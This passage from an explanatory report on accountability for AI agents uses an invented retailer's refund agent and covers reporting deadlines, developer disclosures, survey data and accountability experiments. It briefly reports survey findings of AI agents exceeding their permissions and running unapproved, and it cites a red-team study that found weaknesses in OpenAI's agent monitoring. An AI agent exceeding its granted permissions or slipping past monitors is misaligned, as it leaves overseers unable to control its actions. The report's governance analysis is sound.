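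Some victims will not have an account with the retailer or know that an agent was involved. IMDA recommends giving users a human contact for when an agent malfunctions. The retailer should publish that contact so that these victims can use it too.

A plan that nobody has practised may contain outdated telephone numbers. In a drill, the finance director could tell the on-call engineer one evening that the agent is refunding every order. The drill would show whether the engineer stops the agent or starts looking for Ellis, and whether customer service can still process refunds by hand. IMDA warns that employees may forget how to do work that agents have taken over, so the drill should include some manual refunds.

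### Reporting deadlines

Which deadlines apply depends on the kind of harm and the kind of company. These are the main ones in the EU:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that control personal data | 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
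| NIS2, the cyber security directive | Companies in listed sectors, such as energy, health and online marketplaces | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| DORA, for financial companies | Banks, insurers and others | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected products | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours |

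The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or probably did. The deadlines in the table are the latest permitted dates, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first. During its investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

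Article 73's reporting duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its current status is confusing. The summer's amendments postponed the obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a later chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little to apply to until those rules take effect. For uses such as recruitment, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that this will happen on 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking systems were late. The guidance on Article 73 was also late. The Commission had until 2 August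 2025 to issue it, but published a draft for consultation that September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

The data-protection deadline is more urgent for most deployers, and the UK has the same 72-hour rule. An agent may well trigger it by deleting a customer's photographs or emailing one customer's bank details to another, because a breach includes losing personal data as well as exposing it. A wrong refund of £180 does not trigger it. If the retailer discovers a breach at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it has until 6 p.m. on Monday to report it. If the breach puts people at high risk, the retailer must also tell them without undue delay.

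The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties were set to begin on 11 September 2026, so they are new to many software suppliers. A separate EU proposal would amend the GDPR and NIS2, but as of 1 July it still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Because the rules may change again, legal staff should check the table at every readiness review.

### The refund agent's readiness file

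The results of the review should fit on one page, or the person on call will not read them. This invented example dates from the review that followed Ellis's appointment on 1 April:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | refund-agent-01; pays refunds under the returns policy |
| Owner | Tom Ellis, head of customer service; accepted 15 April |
| Limits | £100 a refund and £4,000 a day without approval; the finance director agreed to both on 15 April |
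| Reason for £100 | About 200 refunds a month exceed it, which two trained approvers can check properly |
| Expected loss | £400 a month; accepted by Ellis |
| Worst likely weekend | £8,000; accepted by the finance director |
| Forbidden payments | 14 April: the payment system refused £180, £100.01 and a second £90 for the same order |
| Stop test | 12 April, 9 p.m.: all three switches worked; the slowest took six minutes |
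| Reconstruction test | 13 April: the auditor explained a March refund in 25 minutes, but could not see what the approver had seen; engineers now store the summary |
| May stop it | Ellis, his deputy, and the staff on call in engineering, security and finance |
| Stop at once if | Ten undeserved refunds in a day, or any payment above £100 without approval |
| Incident lead | Ellis; the head of security if someone has stolen the key |
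| Notifications | Legal for regulators, customer service for customers |
| Known weakness | The supplier gives only two days' notice of a new model |
| Next review | 31 July, or after any change on the trigger list |

The known weakness is worth including even though it is embarrassing. If a new model causes trouble in May, the record will show that the managers knew about the short notice and accepted it.

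### Replaying the £180 error

Suppose the wrong refund leaves the bank on 20 May, and the retailer has no readiness file. The finance director asks customer service, where staff believe engineering sets the limits. The engineers say they built what customer service asked for. The log contains the word "approved" but no name. Nobody knows whether the agent could do it again or is sure who may switch it off, so it keeps running while they argue. After two weeks, a manager decides that Joe Marsh must have approved the payment because he was on duty that afternoon. Joe may have done nothing wrong, but he has no record to defend himself with.

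With the file, whether the team prevents the mistake depends on its cause. Suppose an engineer updated the payment tool on 19 May and accidentally removed the £100 check. Tool changes are on the trigger list, so if the team follows the list, it tests the forbidden payments again before release. The system pays £180 to the test account, the engineer restores the check, and the customer's refund waits for approval.

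If Joe approved the refund after glancing at the agent's summary, none of the tests would have prevented it. But the weekly check of paid refunds finds the payment, and the stored summary shows that the return date was missing. Ellis explains this to the finance director the next day, and Nair adds the date to the approval screen. Nobody has to stop the agent or guess who was involved.

If the review takes 40 hours of staff time at £40 an hour, it costs £1,600. The faulty weekend would cost £36,000 without a working daily cap and £8,000 with one, so the review pays for itself if it has about a 6% chance of preventing that extra £28,000 loss. Preventing a single £180 mistake would not justify the expense. The same 40 hours would also be much harder to justify for an agent that can only recommend refunds.

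## Do organisations do this, and does it help?

The refund agent's readiness review is worth doing only if it has a reasonable chance of preventing a bad weekend, and no published study seems to have measured that chance. There is better evidence on how many organisations name owners and keep usable records, and on whether people decide more carefully when they know they will have to explain their decisions.

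### What developers disclose

A company that buys an agent depends partly on what the developer chooses to publish about it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. It covered eight facts about each agent's safety, such as whether anyone other than its developer had tested it. Of the 240 possible entries, 135 were empty. For business workflow agents, the kind a retailer might buy, 66% of the entries were empty, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

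Only four agents came with a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Reports on the underlying model are more common, but they leave out the agent's tools, memory and permissions.

Twenty of the agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had none, although they can run by themselves, and some business platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not just one. Outsiders get even less help. Six agents presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could confirm their source.

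An empty entry means that Staufer and colleagues found no public information, though the developer may have done work it did not publish. The researchers did not test the agents, and developers sent substantive comments on only four of the 30. Large customers may also receive unpublished documents under contract.

AI Agent Index's *Further Details* concludes that, with so many companies involved in each agent, "no single entity bears clear responsibility". That is too strong for a deployer, which still has to answer to its own customers, but it is a fairly good description of the difficulty of testing. HubSpot, for example, cannot foresee every use its customers make of its agent builder, and the customers cannot inspect the model inside it.

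### What organisations say about themselves

Surveys differ widely on whether agents have owners. Ivanti (2026), a software company, surveyed IT professionals and office workers in six countries. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* reports that 85% of the IT professionals said every agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said that accountability held up in practice. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, reports in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* that only 15% of its survey respondents said more than three quarters of their agents had defined ownership.

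Both results could be true. Ivanti asked IT staff about their own department, where they probably know the agents and have some reason to vouch for them. The other survey covered whole organisations, and more than half of its respondents reported agents that nobody had approved.

When an AI agent has an owner, it is often not the business manager. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports that 28% of respondents said security or IT is held responsible when an agent does something unintended, 25% said developers, and only 18% said business or product owners. Another 15% did not know. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports a separate survey of business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne, in which 37% said AI had made it unclear who owned a decision.

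There is less evidence on registries, and it is indirect. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 82% of organisations had agents they did not know about, which suggests any registry they keep is incomplete. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) surveyed senior executives at large American companies, and only 26% said they could not detect unauthorised agents, according to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026). The two figures measure different things, since a company has to detect an unknown agent before it can report having had one.

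Only 26% of respondents to an Arkose Labs survey were very confident they could prove that an agent had caused an incident, according to *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026).

Most of these surveys have a sponsor with something to sell:

| Survey | Who answered | Who paid, and what it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanti | 1,500 IT professionals and 2,400 office workers at organisations of at least 500 people, February–March 2026 | Ivanti; IT management software |
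| Cloud Security Alliance, on ownership | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | Zenity; security for AI agents. It also helped write the questions |
| Baron | 228 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | Aembit; identity management for agents. It also helped write the questions |
| Arkose Labs, cited by Stojan | 300 enterprise leaders, February 2026 | Arkose Labs; protection against bots and fraud |
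| EY | 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth over $1 billion | EY; audits and consulting |
| Vanson Bourne, cited by Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | Not named, though the head of the consultancy Avanade comments on the results |

The survey on unknown agents probably belongs with them, because the Cloud Security Alliance listed a press contact for Token Security, which sells identity security.

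Survey sponsors can make a problem look worse by the way they describe real answers. According to Baron's summary, 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" an agent's actions from a person's, but that figure includes everyone who did not choose the top answer, "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or the person who started them. Zenity's chief executive described agents exceeding their permissions as routine for nine in ten organisations. In his own survey, it had happened at 53%, and he seems to have reached the higher figure by counting everyone who did not answer "never".

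Survey figures deserve more trust when they make the sponsor's product look less necessary. Ivanti had no obvious reason to exaggerate the 85% who say they have named owners, nor EY the 98% who have a formal AI policy. Most large companies probably have policies, and many have named owners on paper, but far fewer expect the arrangement to work under pressure. These are all opinions, though. Nobody asked the respondents to pick an action from last month and explain it from the records, as the retailer's auditor did. Similarly, Elsayed and Jones found that 76% of the governance executives they surveyed rated audit trails as critical or highly critical, which shows that executives want audit trails but not whether they have them.

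Outside testers can find faults that a questionnaire would miss. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) found several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. OpenAI has since said that it patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated the patches when Reuters published *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

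### Do accountable companies have fewer problems?

Some surveys suggest that these practices help. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) links senior leadership of AI governance to fewer problems in using AI. A 2025 EY survey of nearly 1,000 executives found that companies with defined principles for responsible AI experienced 30% fewer risks, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

These correlations could have other causes. A company with money and good engineers may have both principles and fewer accidents. Counting incidents also creates a bias in the opposite direction, because companies with better records find more of their mistakes. Suppose one retailer's agents make 20 serious mistakes a year and it records four of them, while another's make ten and it records nine. The second retailer's agents make half as many mistakes, but it reports more than twice as many incidents. Comparing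 reported incidents therefore cannot show whether accountability works unless somebody counts the mistakes in the same way at both companies.

### Experiments on having to explain yourself

Psychologists have tested accountability more carefully, though mostly without AI. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that having to justify a decision sometimes improved people's thinking, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made it worse. It helped most when people learned before forming an opinion that they would answer to a well-informed audience with a legitimate reason to ask. The audience also had to care about accuracy and how people reached the decision, without revealing its own views.

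In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence from a murder case. Those who did not expect to justify their verdict gave too much weight to whatever they had read first. Telling people beforehand that they would have to justify it prevented this, but telling them after they had read the evidence made no difference. In later work with Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, Tetlock found that people who knew their audience's politics shifted their stated opinions towards them. People who did not know their audience's politics thought in a more balanced way, unless they had already committed themselves to a position. Those people looked for reasons why they had been right.

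Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw (1992) studied decisions to keep spending on a failing product. People who expected others to judge how they made the decision were less inclined to spend more than people who expected others to judge the outcome.

This is an argument for appointing the refund agent's owner early. If Tom Ellis, the owner, knows in April that he will have to explain the £100 limit, he may examine it properly. He is more likely to defend it if he only finds out in June, after a bad weekend. The finance director should also ask how Ellis chose the limit before saying what it should have been.

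Holding people accountable does not give them knowledge they lack. An approver who cannot see the return date will not notice that it has passed, even if there are consequences for missing it. Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability reduced errors that came from lazy thinking, but not errors that people needed special training to avoid. It could even increase some errors, because people who were anxious to use all the information also used the irrelevant parts.

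Most of these experiments used students, who made one hypothetical decision and explained it to a researcher they would never meet again. Ellis has to answer to the same finance director for years. That might make him more careful, or teach him which answers the director likes.

### Accountability and automation bias

A 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick comes much closer to overseeing an agent. They returned to their simulated flying task, in which students had relied too much on a computer aid, but this time told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events that the aid had failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice less often. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as response speed, did not have the same benefit.

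So a retailer that questions its approvers about their speed may get fast approvals and no extra care. It should question them about decisions that turned out to be wrong, including good requests they rejected.

The benefit may be smaller among professionals. In a 1998 study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable had no clear effect. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. They may simply have been more conscientious, and a company cannot make people conscientious by listing them in a registry.

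### New York City's audit law

New York City has tried to make employers accountable for the automated tools they use to choose job applicants or candidates for promotion. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in the city about the tool.

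The central figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group ÷ selection rate for the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50% of the men and 40% of the women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a very low ratio and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audits and notices to candidates. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law.

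The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department in charge relied mainly on complaints but received only two in about two years. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right place.

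Hardly anyone seems to have done the audits, so we can learn less from this law about whether audits reduce bias than about what happens when a law creates a duty to publish but nobody regularly checks. In Bovens's terms, there was an actor and a document, but the forum rarely asked questions. A law on agents would probably fail in the same way if it let deployers decide for themselves whether it covered them.

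Audits have worked in other fields. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than an agent's judgement, but the experiment suggests that who pays the auditor may matter more than whether the law requires an audit.

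### Paperwork in place of safety

Critics of accountability schemes worry that companies will produce documents and neglect the agents, and there is some evidence for this. In Stacker's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026), 91% of executives said their organisations had AI governance policies, and 79% said employees worked around them. EY found that 47% of the companies using or testing agents had bypassed their governance to meet a deadline.

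A good procedure may help less than expected when it is made compulsory, as happened with surgical checklists in Ontario. A 2009 study in eight cities around the world found that deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when surgical teams used a short safety checklist. Ontario then required its hospitals to use checklists, and nearly all reported doing so, but a 2014 study of 101 of them found no significant fall in deaths. The checklist may have helped less there because standards were already high, or because some staff ticked the boxes without having the conversations it called for.

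The best reply is to test the controls, as the retailer did in its readiness review. Of the companies in EY's survey that put agents and other AI through formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems, and Neely writes that the reviews then changed decisions about deployment. EY sells such reviews, so the figure may overstate their value. Neely suggests that companies ask when a review last changed a decision, which is a useful test for any of them.

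### The owner as scapegoat

A company could also name an owner so that it has someone to blame, and the survey results give some reason to worry about this. If 85% of IT professionals have a named owner for every agent but only 42% think accountability works, some of those owners probably lack the power to do the job. Baron's figures suggest that security staff and developers often answer for agents whose purpose somebody else chose.

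Giving owners powers that match their duties removes much of the unfairness, but a chief executive could still sack Ellis to satisfy a newspaper. Having no owner would not protect anyone either, because the blame could then fall on Joe Marsh, who approves refunds and has even less control than Ellis.

Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations. A retailer could make a similar promise to employees who report a fault quickly, while still expecting the owner to explain it.

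### What small firms can afford

The fixed cost of accountability burdens small companies most. If a shop's agent pays 50 refunds a month, averaging £40 each, and one in 200 is wrong, the shop loses £10 a month. A £1,600 readiness review would take more than 13 years to pay for itself, even if it prevented every mistake.

The shop does not need that review. It can set a daily cap of £200 in a few minutes, which limits the loss over a weekend to £400, and have someone read a sample of refunds each week. The main expense is staff time. Computing is not much of an obstacle, since Nian and colleagues' logging tool added only about eight milliseconds to a typical request.

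Suppliers can spare small customers much of the work. When Railway made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, it protected every customer, including those who had never thought about who owned their agents. But a small firm has little power to demand such features, and Staufer and colleagues' empty entries suggest that it often cannot find out whether a supplier offers them. The surveys provide little information about small firms, because Ivanti excluded organisations with fewer than 500 people and EY looked only at companies worth over a billion dollars.

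### Owners who refuse everything

Ellis could protect himself by cutting the agent's limit from £100 to £20. Hundreds more refunds would then wait for approval, customers would complain, and Joe would have less time for each decision. The retailer might even make more mistakes.

Experimental evidence supports this objection. In 1994 Tetlock and Boettger asked people to decide whether a drug that would help many patients but harm some should be on the market. People who had to justify their decisions were more inclined to leave things as they were, and to delay the choice or pass it to someone else. An owner who must explain every wrong payment but never a late refund is tempted to do the same.

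The finance director can reduce over-caution by requiring Ellis to explain late and wrongly refused refunds as well as undeserved ones, and by not penalising him for losses within the £400 a month that the retailer agreed to accept. At present, haste looks more common than over-caution. Nearly half of the companies in EY's survey that used or tested agents had skipped their own rules to meet a deadline.

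### A study that would settle it

An inexpensive first study could repeat Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands, but tell half of the testers beforehand that they would have to justify their decisions. This would test whether Skitka and her colleagues' result holds for AI agents, though not whether a whole system of owners and records prevents harm.

To find out whether these accountability arrangements help, researchers would have to assign them at random. A large company with thousands of agents could divide them into four groups. Agents in the first would each have an owner who regularly answers to a superior, those in the second would have complete records, those in the third would have both, and those in the fourth would keep the company's usual arrangements. The same independent reviewers would examine a random sample of actions from every group, so that an agent with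 better records would not look worse merely because its errors were easier to find.

Serious incidents are rare, so the study would have to be large. A standard formula gives the number of agents needed in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of agents in each group that have an incident, and 7.84 reflects the 80% chance and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. If 2% of ordinary agents cause a serious incident in a year and accountability halves that, each group needs about 2,300 agents. Each group needs more if many of its agents share staff, because their results are then not independent.

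Researchers could get faster answers by planting faults. For example, they could remove the payment limit from a test copy of an agent and measure how long people took to notice and stop it. Knowing what they had changed, they could also check whether the company's investigation found the true cause or blamed an innocent employee. They should count staff hours and the legitimate requests that the company delayed or refused, because preventing mistakes by stopping useful work would not be a success.

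A company that wants all its agents to have owners could assign owners one department at a time, in random order, and compare the departments that have started with those still waiting. The results might not apply to a firm as small as PocketOS.
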